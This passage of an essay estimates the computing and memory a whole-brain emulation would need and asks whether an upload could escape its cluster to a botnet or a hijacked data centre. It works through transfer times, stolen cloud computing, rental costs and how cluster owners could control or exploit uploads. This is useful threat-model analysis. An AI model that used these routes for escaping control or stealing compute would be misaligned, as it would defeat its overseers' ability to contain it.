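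He also scales up from computer programs that do part of the brain's work. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), a shorter account, describes an image-recognition program that needs about 10^9 operations per picture. At ten pictures a second, roughly as many as a person can recognize, it would need 10^10 FLOP/s. Carlsmith assumes that matching human vision on this task would take a hundred times more, and that the task uses between 0.01 and 0.1 percent of the brain's capacity. This gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the whole brain. He calls these assumptions "very made-up", and the result is useful mainly as a check that the first method's estimate isn't much too low.

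Another method starts from the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information, which computers do constantly in ordinary arithmetic. Even an ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could do only about 7 × 10^21 of these arithmetic operations a second. This isn't a strict upper limit on the computation needed to match the brain, because the brain might compute without erasing so many bits, but several experts told Carlsmith that the true requirement was far lower.

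Finally, Carlsmith mentions estimates based on how much information the brain moves around. One, from a comparison of the brain with supercomputers, is 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, but he hasn't checked it.

The event-driven five-compartment model needs about 300 times as much compute as Carlsmith's central estimate, mostly because of how it models neurons. It uses 3.45 million FLOP/s per neuron, more than three times the top of Carlsmith's range. A simpler neuron model would close much of the gap, and he expects many computational neuroscientists would consider even his upper figure unnecessary.

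### What the estimate leaves out

Carlsmith assumes that the computer has as much memory and bandwidth as it needs, and warns readers not to infer from his numbers which real computers could match a brain. Fifteen H100s have 1.2 TB of memory in total, or about a twentieth of a bit for each of 170 trillion synapses. Storing one byte per synapse would take 170 TB, the memory of more than 2,000 H100s, even without recording which neurons each synapse connects.

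Eugene Izhikevich simulated a network the size of a human brain, but he didn't have the 10,000 TB of memory needed to store the strengths of its synapses. His program therefore regenerated the network's anatomy at every step. An upload couldn't do this, because its wiring has to match a particular person's.

Learning is another weak point, and Carlsmith regards it as one of the largest uncertainties in his main method. If a program had to update each synapse every millisecond, even one operation per update would require 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s.

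Later forum discussions have mostly been about how much arithmetic an emulation needs. One commenter spent months on the question using different sources and also arrived at about 10^15 FLOP/s, but added that this figure covers processes lasting seconds and that slower ones need separate treatment. Another argued for 10^14 simple operations a second, which a single data-centre processor can do. Lowering the figure further would make little difference to a botnet, because memory is already the bigger problem.

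For an upload, the most important limitation of Carlsmith's estimate is that it covers only what it takes to match the quality of a person's outputs given the same inputs, such as writing working code or competently reviewing a scientific paper. He explicitly leaves out whether the system would be conscious or would continue a particular person's identity. A program could pass all his tests without having anyone's childhood memories. Fifteen H100s might therefore run a mind as capable as a person's, but the estimate gives no reason to think they could run a particular person's mind.

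### Deleting weak synapses

The most direct way to shrink an upload is pruning, which deletes its weakest synapses. The lower end of the published range of 10,000 to 40,000 H100s already depends on pruning.

A few strong synapses provide much of a neuron's input, so deleting the weak ones does less damage than deleting the same number at random. Suppose, for example, that the natural logarithms of the synapses' strengths follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The weakest half would then have only 16 percent of the total strength. But the weakest 90 percent would have 61 percent, so deleting them would remove most of the neuron's input. The program could strengthen the remaining synapses to compensate, but the neuron would then respond to different patterns of spikes.

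Carlsmith mentions some reasons to think a simplified emulation might work. Neurons are noisy and partly redundant, and large groups of them often vary together in only a few ways, so modelling each one separately may be excessive. Artificial neural networks can also work well after losing most of their connections, but programmers usually retrain them after pruning, using a task with known answers. Retraining a pruned upload would require a record of how the person would have thought and behaved. Choosing which synapses to prune could also be difficult, because their strength at one moment may not show which ones hold an important memory.

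The table shows how far pruning could go, starting from the 3.5 petabytes that an emulation needs if it can form new memories.

| What remains | Memory | Home computers with 8 GB free |
|---|---|---|
| All the synapses | 3.5 PB | 440,000 |
| Half the synapses | 1.75 PB | 220,000 |
| A tenth of the synapses | 0.35 PB | 44,000 |
| Neurons without any synapses | 7 TB | 860 |

The neurons alone wouldn't fit on a home computer. A computer with 32 GB of memory could hold about 1.6 billion synapses, or one for every 55 neurons, even if it set aside no memory for the neurons themselves. Pruning could make a botnet more practical, but it can't fit a complete copy of the emulation on each computer.

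Storing the synapses more compactly has a limit too. It takes 37 bits to identify one of 86 billion neurons, and perhaps 3 more to record a synapse's strength. At 5 bytes per synapse, the wiring would take 0.85 petabytes, and shorter addresses for nearby neurons might halve that. These figures cover only the saved file, and a running emulation also has to track how recently each synapse has been active.

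### Training a smaller model to imitate the upload

A more radical approach is to replace the biological model with a smaller artificial neural network. Researchers would run the full emulation in many situations, record what it did, and adjust the numbers in the smaller network until it responded the same way. AI developers call this distillation and often use it to make a small model imitate a larger one.

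No one has tried this with a human emulation, because there isn't one to imitate. The closest evidence comes from networks trained to imitate neurons, and it is mixed. Carlsmith discusses one that reproduces the behaviour of a detailed model neuron. Scaled up to the whole brain, it might need about 10^21 FLOP/s, some 3,000 times more than the event-driven five-compartment model. Networks that predict the output of the retina suggest 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s for the whole brain, although Carlsmith suspects that they use more computing power than necessary. But fairly small networks trained only to recognize pictures are among the best predictors of activity in the brain's visual areas. Reproducing a brain area's function may therefore take much less computing power than reproducing how its cells behave.

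How much the smaller network can learn depends on what the researchers record. At one spike a second per neuron and four bytes per spike, the full emulation would produce about 340 GB of spike data every simulated second. Its speech would carry perhaps 5 bytes of information a second, so collecting 2.7 petabytes from speech alone would take 17 million years. A good imitation presumably doesn't need all of that data, but a few months of conversation would reveal very little of what a person knows.

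Recording spikes doesn't entirely solve the problem because, as Zanichelli and colleagues point out, many different settings of a neural model can produce the same recorded activity, even when the wiring is known. Researchers can narrow these down by stimulating chosen neurons and watching how others respond. That is difficult in a living brain but would be easy in an emulation, where they could change any neuron and rerun the same moment. Distilling an upload might therefore be easier than building it was.

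Someone would still have to run the full emulation for long enough to collect the data. At $40,000 an hour, the middle of the earlier cost range, one subjective year would cost about $350 million. An upload running on a botnet at a hundredth of real time would take a century to produce the same data. Someone would almost certainly have to make the smaller version in a data centre before any escape.

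Distillation is most likely to work for short stretches of behaviour, such as the next sentence in a conversation. Changes in someone's beliefs and plans over months are harder to reproduce, because small errors can add up and some changes appear only in long recordings.

### Would it still be the same person?

By the strict definition, a small network that only matches the upload's behaviour isn't an emulation, but that doesn't settle whether it is the same person. Some philosophers think a person survives wherever enough of their memories, character and intentions continue. On that view, a very good simplified version might count as the same person, and one that had lost half its memories might count as that person to a lesser degree. Others think survival requires the same body or brain, which would rule out even the detailed emulation.

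Science hasn't settled whether a simplified emulation would still be the same person. Zanichelli and colleagues leave personality preservation out of their survey, even for detailed emulations. Researchers could at least compare a simplified version with the full one by asking both about obscure memories, giving them the same difficult choices, and checking again after several subjective months. Most people consider someone the same person after a stroke or years of medication, so small differences needn't mean that the simplified version is someone else.

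An upload deciding whether to send a simplified version of itself to a botnet would care about the answer, but other people might care more about whether that version kept the upload's abilities and goals.

### How long until a home computer could hold an upload?

If nobody can shrink the model, home computers might eventually have enough memory to hold it. The model's 3.5 petabytes are about 110,000 times the memory of a 32 GB home computer, so the computer's memory would have to double almost 17 times.

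El Capitan, which entered service in 2024, has 540 times as much memory as the Earth Simulator had in 2004. That is nine doublings in 20 years, or one every 2.2 years. At this rate, the 17 doublings home computers need to reach 3.5 petabytes would take about 37 years, until the early 2060s. But supercomputers have become larger and more expensive, so some of that growth came from buying more hardware. Memory in home computers has grown more slowly, from about 512 MB in a typical new machine in 2005 to 16 GB in 2025, or one doubling every four years. At that pace, they would reach 3.5 petabytes in the 2090s.

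Both dates depend on the doubtful assumption that a roughly 20-year-old trend will continue for another 37 years or more. Memory chips have become harder to shrink, and households probably wouldn't buy petabytes of memory unless some other use for it appeared. The model's requirements are just as uncertain. Deleting 90 percent of the synapses would save a little over three doublings, or 7 to 13 years. An emulation that needed the 1,000 petabytes of level 6 would take another eight doublings, or 18 to 33 years.

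An upload that fit in memory would still run slowly. A home computer of the mid-2020s can read roughly 100 GB a second from memory, and the event-driven model moves about 11 petabytes for each simulated second, so simulating one second would take about 30 hours. If memory speed kept growing 1.6-fold every two years, a home computer in the early 2060s would read memory about 6,000 times faster. It would then need 18 seconds at best for each simulated second, or one to three minutes at the speeds processors reach with scattered data.

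Even so, each hijacked computer could then run its own complete copy, as in the simplest and most alarming version of the scenario.

### The assumption that matters most

The answer depends most on how much information a particular person's mind requires. Running the emulation slowly doesn't reduce the memory needed, but deleting synapses might reduce it by a factor of two to ten. Depending on which of the two memory trends holds, ten years of better hardware would reduce the number of computers needed by a factor of 6 to 23.

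A successful simplified emulation could do far more. If it fit in 1.2 TB of memory, as much as fifteen H100s have, it would be about 3,000 times smaller than the detailed model. About 150 home computers with 8 GB free each could hold it, and a network of a million could hold more than 6,000 copies. Its designers could arrange it in layers, like the language models that volunteers run with Petals, so that each computer sent its results only to the next. With 50 ms of latency per step, one pass through 150 computers would take at least 7.5 seconds. That would be slow for a conversation but fast enough for writing letters.

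Carlsmith's estimate makes this seem more feasible than it is, because it covers the arithmetic needed for a generally capable mind, not whether 1.2 TB could hold a particular person's memories and character. Nobody can test that until a detailed emulation exists to compare with the smaller one.

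## Could an emulation move to a hijacked data centre instead?

Home computers make poor hosts for a detailed emulation mainly because the links between them are slow and their owners keep switching them off. A data centre has neither problem, and its processors have far more memory than a home computer, so fewer are needed to hold the whole brain. The difficulties are copying a file of several petabytes to the data centre and keeping control of hardware that somebody else is paying for.

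### Why a data centre passes the communication test

If 34,000 H100s hold the 2.7 petabytes of synapses in the five-compartment model, each has about 5 billion synapses and 2.5 million neurons. With random wiring and one spike a second per neuron, each H100 sends 5 billion messages a second, or 160 Gbit/s at four bytes per message. In clusters built for AI, each H100 usually has its own 400 Gbit/s link, so sending the spikes for each simulated millisecond takes 0.4 ms. By the same calculation, a home computer would have to send 16 Gbit/s over a line that carries 50 Mbit/s.

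Packets are also much fuller. In each simulated millisecond, an H100 sends about 150 spikes to each of the other H100s, while a home computer sends one or two to each of the other home computers.

Latency isn't a problem either, since messages inside the building take only microseconds. The emulation wouldn't need to fit in one building. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI data centres, usually counts buildings less than 10 km apart as one data centre. Light takes 0.05 ms to cross 10 km of fibre, so an emulation with a biological delay of 1 ms could still run at 20 times real time. But Epoch notes that the buildings on a site may not be networked together, so a site's total capacity can overstate what one program could use.

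Data-centre hardware fails far less often than home computers leave a network. When Meta trained its Llama 3 language model on 16,384 H100s in 2024, it counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At the same rate, 34,000 H100s would have one every hour and a half, while the network of 340,000 home computers lost nine machines a second. Checkpoints are also practical in a data centre, because an H100 could send the contents of its memory to another machine in under two seconds.

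These calculations show only that the links are fast enough. Lu and colleagues' whole-brain simulation had 200 Gbit/s links and still ran at least 65 times slower than real time, so a real-time emulation would need better software, newer hardware or both.

### How long would the move take?

The shortest possible transfer time is the file's size divided by the line's speed. The 2.7 petabytes are 2.16 × 10^16 bits. The table also includes the most compact file that seemed plausible earlier, which uses 5 bytes per synapse, and the 1.2 TB that would fit in the memory of fifteen H100s.

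| Outgoing line | Full state, 2.7 PB | Compact file, 0.85 PB | Simplified emulation, 1.2 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Mbit/s | nearly 7 years | 2.2 years | 27 hours |
| 1 Gbit/s | 250 days | 79 days | 2.7 hours |
| 10 Gbit/s | 25 days | 8 days | 16 minutes |
| 100 Gbit/s | 2.5 days | 19 hours | 1.6 minutes |

Sending the data to many machines at once doesn't make the transfer faster. Each of 340,000 home computers would need only 8 GB, which it could receive in 21 minutes at 50 Mbit/s, but the sender would need a 17 Tbit/s line to supply them all at that speed. Over a 100 Gbit/s line, the transfer would still take 2.5 days. File-sharing networks can spread a popular film faster because every recipient downloads the same file and can pass on the parts it already has. Here each machine needs a different piece of the brain, so the original site has to send all the data itself.

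Within a single data centre, the move could take seconds because every H100 can send its share of the emulation over its own link. The data centre would need a second, equally large set of free processors to receive it.

The compact file saves time by leaving out how recently each synapse was active. A copy started from it would have to rebuild this short-term state. That might be no worse than coming round after fainting, but nobody has tested it.

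If the emulation keeps running during the 2.5-day transfer, its synapses keep changing, and the first data to arrive are out of date by the end. At one spike per synapse per second, almost every synapse will have been active many times, so sending the changes could take nearly as long as sending everything again. The simplest solution is to pause the emulation, or to send a saved state and let the original keep running. The second option makes a copy instead of moving the original, so there are now two minds with the same past, and the one in the new data centre lacks the last 2.5 days.

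An older copy stored elsewhere would change these figures more than any compression. The upload could start that copy with a short message and lose everything since the save, or it could send only the differences. Suppose 1 percent of the synapses have changed enough to matter. Identifying one of 170 trillion synapses takes 6 bytes, and recording its new strength could take one more, so the update would be about 12 TB. Sending it would take 11 days at 100 Mbit/s or 16 minutes at 100 Gbit/s. The 1 percent is a guess, because nobody knows how much of a brain's wiring a month of experience alters.

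A human helper could carry the data on drives instead of sending it over a network connection. Manufacturers have announced solid-state drives of about 245 TB, and a dozen of these could hold the full state and fit in a suitcase.

### How much power would it use?

The earlier estimate was that a real-time emulation needs 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, depending on how many synapses its makers delete. An H100 uses up to 700 watts, so the processors alone would draw 7 to 28 MW.

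Real sites use about twice that, because the servers also contain ordinary processors, network cards and fans. Globaia (2026), which republishes Epoch's data on individual sites, lists a data centre in Atlanta where 11,000 H100s and about 1,400 older processors draw 17.3 MW. Microsoft's first 13,000 H100s in San Antonio drew 19 MW. At roughly 1.5 kW per H100, an emulation would need 15 to 60 MW. Cooling and other overheads add 20 to 50 percent, according to Epoch.

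### How many sites are large enough?

In early September 2026, Globaia's list had 86 sites with about 13.9 million H100-equivalents in total. At 20,000 per emulation, that would be enough for nearly 700. In January 2023, the same sites had about 240,000, enough for twelve.

Almost every site on the list is large enough, or soon will be. Only three of the 86 would have fewer than 40,000 H100-equivalents when complete, and the smallest has 11,470. The biggest in Epoch's late November figures was Colossus 2 in Memphis, owned by SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), with 1.475 million. Oracle's site in Abilene, Texas, which serves OpenAI, had just over a million. Next came an Amazon site for Anthropic and sites belonging to Meta and Microsoft.

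An emulation is limited by memory, which these counts of H100-equivalents don't measure. Globaia's *The Build-out* explains that Epoch converts each type of chip according to how fast it does 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision kind that suits AI. Multiplying the number of chips of each type by the memory per chip gives a better idea of which sites could hold an emulation. The table does this for five of the smaller sites, assuming 80 GB for an H100, 96 GB for an H20 and 288 GB for a B300.

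| Site | Main processors | H100-equivalents | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI, Atlanta | 11,000 H100s | 11,470 | about 1 PB |
| Alibaba, Zhangbei | 213,000 H20s | 31,885 | 20.5 PB |
| CoreWeave, Dalton | 12,750 B300s | 32,239 | 3.7 PB |
| Microsoft, San Antonio | 12,963 H100s and 12,750 B300s | 45,174 | 4.7 PB |
| Firmus, Melbourne | 18,400 B300s | 46,488 | 5.3 PB |

An emulation that forms memories and keeps all its synapses needs about 3.5 petabytes. Four of the five sites have that much, and the Atlanta site could hold only a heavily pruned version. The Alibaba site looks small by processing power, the usual measure, but could hold nearly six complete emulations. Its chips are H20s, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market with much less processing power than the H100, to comply with American export limits, but with more memory.

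The error can also be in the other direction. Some of Google's own chips have far less memory relative to their speed, and an emulation written for Nvidia processors wouldn't run on them without a lot of rewriting.

Processors can also be counted by cluster. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) tracks 460,904 working Nvidia processors of the H100's generation, nearly all of them in a few large systems. State of AI's *Compute Index*, the data page behind it, lists eight systems with more than 10,000 each, from Colossus 1 with 200,000 down to the Swiss supercomputer Alps with 10,752. Even these entries can combine separate machines, as with Meta's 49,152 H100s, which are split between two clusters of 24,576.

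The lists are also incomplete. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that the 86 sites have 44 percent of the world's AI computing power. Only three of them are in China, where outsiders struggle to verify what companies have built. Probably well over a hundred sites could hold a detailed emulation, and perhaps a few dozen companies and governments run them.

A slow upload would have more data centres to choose from, because it could use ordinary servers. The earlier example used 1,750 of them, with 2 TB of memory each, to run an emulation 40 to 200 times slower than real time. With 100 Gbit/s links, exchanging the spikes would add about half a minute to the time needed to simulate each second. Many data centres without AI processors have that many servers, though usually with less memory in each.

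### Is any of this hardware idle?

According to Epoch, AI data centres typically average 60 to 80 percent of their power capacity because of idle time and maintenance. At Colossus 2, the unused part would be equivalent to at least 295,000 H100s, many times what an emulation needs.

But that doesn't mean 295,000 processors are empty. A processor uses less power while it waits for data or for the next batch of work, but its memory stays full of somebody's program. An emulation needs the memory all the time, so it can't run in short gaps in other people's work.

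The rental market gives a better idea of how much hardware is free, and in early 2026 hardly any was available. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that customers struggled to find even 64 H100 or H200 GPUs, and that half the providers contacted had sold out. Buyers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September.

By late November the shortage had eased in parts of Asia. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026) describes operators there that had spare processors after new American rules on supplying Chinese companies. It relies on the head of one trading company, who didn't name the operators or say how many processors they had. Spare capacity on the scale of an emulation does seem to appear from time to time, but its owners are trying to sell it, so they have good reason to keep track of it.

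If the hardware isn't spare, the emulation has to displace a customer. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives an H100 rental price of $2.74 an hour for October. At that price, 20,000 H100s bring in about $1.3 million a day, which their owner would lose from the first day.

### How much computing have thieves taken?

People regularly steal cloud computing, mostly to mine cryptocurrency. Microsoft reported in 2023 that some victims had faced charges of more than $300,000. Two American prosecutions give an idea of how large these thefts can get.

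In 2019, prosecutors accused a man in Singapore of using more than $5 million of cloud computing over a few months in 2017 and 2018 without paying. They said he was briefly one of Amazon's largest customers by data use. A man in Nebraska pleaded guilty after obtaining $3.5 million of computing from two providers between January and August 2021. He used it to mine just under $1 million of cryptocurrency.

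Both thefts were large, but an emulation would need far more computing. Averaged over the whole period, the first was worth roughly $1,500 an hour and the second $600. At $2.74 per H100 per hour, the central estimate of 20,000 H100s would cost $55,000 an hour. The entire $5 million would have run one upload for less than four days.

A newer kind of theft uses stolen access to AI services. Sysdig, a security company, estimated in 2024 that this could cost a victim over $46,000 a day, which would pay for about 50 minutes of an emulation. The upload also couldn't run on this stolen access, because the thief can send questions to the provider's language model but can't replace it with a different program.

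Mining is also a poor guide to what an upload could steal, because a miner can use small, scattered groups of machines, while the emulation needs thousands of processors on one fast network at the same time.

Court cases leave out thefts that nobody noticed, so the largest theft may be bigger than the known record. To run even one emulation, it would have to be dozens of times bigger than that record and last for months rather than days. An intruder who controlled a data centre's own management systems might do better than a customer who doesn't pay, but I know of no public case in which someone secretly ran a program on tens of thousands of data-centre processors for months.

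### Renting the hardware, or being given it

An upload with enough money could rent computers instead of hijacking them. At October's price of $2.74 an hour per H100, the earlier estimate of $20,000 to $80,000 an hour rises to between $27,000 and $110,000. Short-term prices are higher. IntuitionLabs, which compares cloud prices on its blog, gives Amazon's on-demand rate as $6.88 an hour per H100.

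The emulation would need processors mainly for their memory, which newer ones provide at a lower price. The Business Times puts the price of a B300 at $7.19 an hour. At that rate, about 12,000 of them could hold 3.5 petabytes for $87,000 an hour. The 44,000 H100s needed for the same memory would cost $120,000 an hour.

Deals of this size are routine for AI companies. SemiAnalysis describes contracts of four or five years for 50 or 100 MW. A 50 MW contract covers about 24,000 processors of the B300's generation, which together have twice the memory an emulation needs. Owners of hardware on this scale sometimes have to look for tenants, too. Sen, in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*, cites a report that SpaceX was looking for someone to take over about 50,000 H200s at around $5 an hour each. That cluster has 141 GB per processor, enough in total to hold two complete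 emulations. The companies involved hadn't commented on the report.

The obstacle is money, because half of that cluster would cost over $1 billion a year. An upload that did skilled work at $200 an hour without a break would earn less than $2 million a year. It would need its own fortune or a very rich backer, and a person or company to sign the contract.

It is more plausible that an emulation would be given a data centre than that it would hijack one. The makers of the first upload would already have a suitable cluster, and a government or company that valued the upload could offer another. For a detailed emulation, persuading one such owner looks easier than secretly taking $1 million worth of computing a day.

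### If tens of processors were enough

All of this would change if a simplified emulation could run on fifteen H100s, but nobody has shown that it can. It would fit on two standard servers with eight H100s each, which cost $110 an hour in total at Amazon's on-demand price. Fifteen H100s at October's price of $2.74 an hour each would cost $41 an hour.

Copying the file over a 100 Mbit/s line would take 27 hours. Any university or company with a couple of AI servers would have enough hardware, so suitable sites would be almost impossible to count. EconoTimes' price survey alone covers 34 providers that advertise H100s for rent.

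Theft on the documented scale would also be enough. The $600 an hour stolen in the Nebraska case would have paid for five such emulations for about eight months at Amazon's price. Unlike a detailed emulation, each would need only two neighbouring servers, so the thief could spread the emulations across different providers, much as miners do.

But an upload this cheap would have less need to steal computing power. If it worked eight hours a day and kept its servers running all the time, it could cover the rent by charging between $123 and $330 an hour, which is within the range programmers and consultants earn. It could cut that rate by at least half by shutting down when it had no work. Cheaper AI systems would compete for the same jobs, so it might have more trouble finding customers than processors.

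## What does hardware dependence imply for the danger from uploads?

A detailed upload couldn't easily escape from its cluster, and whoever owned the cluster could slow it down, copy it, pause it or delete it. The need for so much hardware therefore reduces the danger from runaway uploads but gives a lot of power to a few companies and governments.

### Why stolen computing power matters

Eckersley and Sandberg argue that the danger from emulation seems to depend strongly on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. Emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can keep control of their processor time, but it is more likely to destabilize geopolitics if that time is easy to steal.

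Hardware dependence matters because it affects how fast a population of uploads could grow. A group that buys or rents its hardware can run only as many copies as it can afford, and its rivals can roughly estimate that number. A group that steals hardware can put each new copy to work stealing more. Its population could then grow quickly with little money, and governments could no longer judge a rival's strength by counting its data centres.

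Whether computing power is "easy to steal" depends on how much of it a single copy needs. Neither hijacked home devices nor the documented thefts of cloud computing come close to supplying enough to run a detailed emulation in real time, so the world currently looks like the safer of Eckersley and Sandberg's two cases. But the largest of those thefts would have been enough to run dozens of simplified emulations, if each could run on fifteen H100s.

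### Why an early emulation might be safer

Eckersley and Sandberg also think emulation would be safer if it arrived sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. This is an argument about hardware overhang, the surplus of computing power that builds up while researchers still lack the software.

Sandberg had worked on the idea before in *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010), which examined a common argument that cheap hardware would soon bring human-level AI. In a blog post about the work, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), Sandberg objected that hardware had improved a billionfold since 1970 without a comparable rise in machine intelligence. Software might therefore be the bottleneck, in which case human-level AI would come late but spread very fast.

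His reasoning also applies to emulations. If a project can get an amount of hardware H and one emulation needs h, the project can run H/h copies. When hardware is the bottleneck, the first emulation starts as soon as H reaches h, so the project can run only one copy until computers get better or cheaper. When neuroscience is the bottleneck, H keeps growing for years after passing h. The project could then run thousands of copies of the first working emulation almost immediately, or use the surplus hardware to run it faster.

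In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) estimated how often each situation would arise. He generated 100,000 possible futures, choosing at random how much detail an emulation needs, how quickly hardware improves, and how long scanning and neuroscience take. He also gave each project a computing budget of $1 million to $1 billion. Emulation arrives once the hardware, scanning and neuroscience are all ready. The table shows the results for two sets of historical data on computing power.

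| | Data from 2006 | Data from 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Median arrival, if emulation ever arrives | 2064 | 2059 |
| Middle half of arrival dates | 2053 to 2080 | 2047 to 2074 |
| Futures in which hardware never becomes good enough | 20% | 51% |
| Hardware arrives last | 56% | 32% |
| Neuroscience arrives last | 35% | 51% |
| Scanning arrives last | 8% | 17% |

Sandberg measures the overhang by how many emulations a million dollars would buy when the technology first arrives. If hardware is the last requirement to be met, that sum buys between a thousandth of an emulation and one. If scanning or neuroscience is last, it often buys fewer than a thousand, but in the most extreme quarter of cases it buys several billion or more. Sandberg doesn't know how seriously to take those extremes, and describes the model as largely a combination of his own guesses. The median arrival date is nearly the same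 with either dataset, but the most common bottleneck differs, so we can't use the model to determine whether to expect an overhang.

Hardware dependence also casts doubt on the idea that developing emulations sooner would be safer. Emulations tend to arrive earlier when neuroscience or scanning is the last requirement to be met than when hardware is, partly because Sandberg assumes that serious scanning research starts within 30 years. An early emulation could therefore still arrive when there is a large surplus of hardware. The order in which the three requirements are met matters more than the date, and Eckersley and Sandberg say the risk probably depends on the order of the research.

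If an emulation uses the five-compartment model, hardware won't be the last technology to be ready. Large enough clusters exist in 2026, while scanning and neuroscience are far behind. The 20,000 H100s needed for one emulation cost $600 million at $30,000 each. A million dollars would buy only a six-hundredth of an emulation, so by Sandberg's measure there is no overhang. But the clusters on Globaia's list, which AI companies built for their own purposes, now have enough hardware for hundreds of emulations. They would be an overhang only for someone who could buy, requisition or steal them.

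If an emulation needed the chemical detail of level 6, hardware might still be the last requirement to be met. One emulation would need almost all the memory of the hardware on that list and thousands of times its processing power.

Sandberg's model includes only processing power because he expected storage to be sufficient many years before processing power was. That is reasonable for his 2008 version of level 5. But memory is the main limit for the event-driven five-compartment model, so estimating the number of possible copies from processing speed alone would overstate it about sevenfold.

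Eckersley and Sandberg also suggest, with less confidence, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because more emulations would then be available at the start. If researchers had stored a hundred scans by the time the models worked, they could start a hundred different people. With only one scan, all the early uploads would be copies of the same person, with the same loyalties and the same mistakes. But a hundred detailed emulations would need about 2 million H100s, so until hardware became cheaper, the owners of the clusters would decide which of the hundred people got to run.

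### Should the research be open?

Eckersley and Sandberg's advice on openness also depends on computer security. They think open technology would be safer if people can secure the computers that run emulations, but may be more dangerous if computers are hopelessly insecure. They lean towards the first view and tentatively recommend open scientific methods and open-source software.

Openness would do less good and less harm if each emulation needed a huge cluster. If the software were published, perhaps a few dozen companies and governments could run it. That would prevent a monopoly, but most people couldn't use the code, and a botnet operator who downloaded it would have no suitable hardware. But if a simplified emulation fit on two servers, thousands of organisations could run it, and nobody could take the code back once it was published.

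Researchers could also publish their methods but keep the brain files secret. The software describes how neurons work in general, while each brain file contains the wiring that makes an upload a particular person.

### What could the owner of a cluster do?

In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon says that groups of copies of a single upload might take over "whether by economic means or by hacking". Only hacking requires stolen hardware, since an owner could use the economic means with legally bought computers.

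Detailed emulations look too expensive to compete with human workers. A skilled person might cost $200 an hour, and an upload doing the same work in real time would cost about 275 times as much. A simplified emulation at $41 an hour would cost about a fifth as much as the person. Shulman's forecast in Inverse's *Brain emulations pose three massive moral questions and a scarily practical one* would then be relevant. He expects emulations to replace human labour, which would double the size of economies while pushing down human wages. Much of the gain would presumably go to whoever owned the emulations and their hardware.

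Uploads could help a government hold power even if they were expensive to run. Salamon points out that an upload could return to a saved copy of itself whenever its mood changed, and that a government could use the same method to keep an upload's goals fixed. Its owner could also test it in hundreds of situations, restarting it each time, to learn exactly how it would respond to an order. A ruler who didn't trust the security services could put copies of one loyal official in the ten most sensitive posts. At October's H100 price, running them around the clock would cost about $4.8 billion a year, which many governments could afford. But an argument or a bribe that persuaded one copy would probably persuade them all.

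Salamon also describes how emulation could extend a technological lead. If one country were four years ahead of its rivals and could run uploads a thousand times faster than people, it would have 4,000 years of thinking time before they caught up. She presents this as time to design safety measures, but the country could just as well use it to design weapons.

This lead is much smaller under the hardware estimates. If a brain is split across 20,000 H100s, each one simulates about 4.3 million neurons and takes about 11 microseconds to update them all. Simulating a brain in real time requires an update every 100 microseconds, so computation time alone limits the upload to about nine times human speed. The practical limit is about five times, according to the 2026 forum post that gave the 20,000 figure, and slow memory could bring it closer to one. At five times human speed, a four-year lead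 gives 20 years of thinking time. An owner could run the upload faster by using more processors, but those processors would then be unavailable for other copies.

Large clusters are also easy to find and hard to defend. Scientific American points out that in one scenario from Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, where all uploads live in a few giant cities, a few big bombs could kill the entire population. Similarly, the owner of a cluster drawing tens of megawatts might lose every upload in one attack. The visibility of large clusters would also help a government inspect or regulate emulations on its territory.

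The greatest harm to uploads themselves could come from lawful use. According to Gizmodo, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger argued in 2003 that developing software capable of suffering would be deeply unethical. Shulman, quoted in Inverse, expects that altering an emulation to mimic drugs, surgery or genetic changes would usually leave it impaired or mentally ill, but might sometimes make it more productive. An employer could try one alteration after another and keep only the version that worked best. Unless uploads were legally recognised as people, this might be treated as editing a file.

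### What if someone stole a brain file?

Copying a brain file takes nothing away from the original, so an upload might never know that somebody had stolen a copy. The thief could start the copy, question it and delete it. The copy would be the most direct victim, but the original could also suffer if the thief learned its passwords or secrets.

The size of the file offers some protection, since few people could steal 2.7 petabytes unnoticed. Even fewer have the 20,000 H100s needed to run the upload in real time, but a thief could run it more slowly. The 1,750 ordinary servers described earlier would take two to eight days to simulate an hour of conversation. The thief could also keep the file for twenty years and run it when hardware was cheaper. The victim might never notice the theft, or might have forgotten it by then, and nobody could prove that every stolen copy was gone.

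Running costs are a weak defence too. An hour of conversation with the copy costs about $55,000 on rented H100s. If the copy refused to answer, the thief could restart it from the same saved state and try a different lie. It wouldn't remember the earlier attempts, so it couldn't learn to be suspicious. A hundred one-hour attempts would cost $5.5 million, which an intelligence service might be willing to pay for the names of a spy's contacts. Cheaper AI workers couldn't replace the copy here because they don't know the names.

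Encryption would protect an upload's file in storage, but ordinary processors need the decrypted data to run the upload. Methods for computing on encrypted data exist, but they slow programs by a factor of thousands or more. For the foreseeable future, uploads would therefore have to trust whoever controlled their hardware.

Someone might also imitate an upload without stealing its file. A commenter in a forum discussion about digital immortality worried that an attacker who could question an upload often enough could train a separate model on its answers and use it to predict the upload's behavior. A few months of conversation wouldn't be enough to reproduce the person but might be enough to guess which threats or offers would work.

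In *Link; Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, a thread on a science-fiction forum, the original poster picks out a scenario called "The Attacker Always Wins" from Eckersley and Sandberg's paper, and adds that a highly competent AI could probably hack or enslave an upload fairly easily. If so, uploads may be more likely to need protection from hackers than to become dangerous hackers themselves.

### Could emulation research be harmful before it succeeds?

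Another danger comes from the research itself. A forum essay argues that emulation research is harmful by default because AI developers could use any of its intermediate discoveries long before anyone had emulated a person. To build a whole emulation, researchers first have to learn how individual neurons change over time, how circuits learn, and how different brain areas work together.

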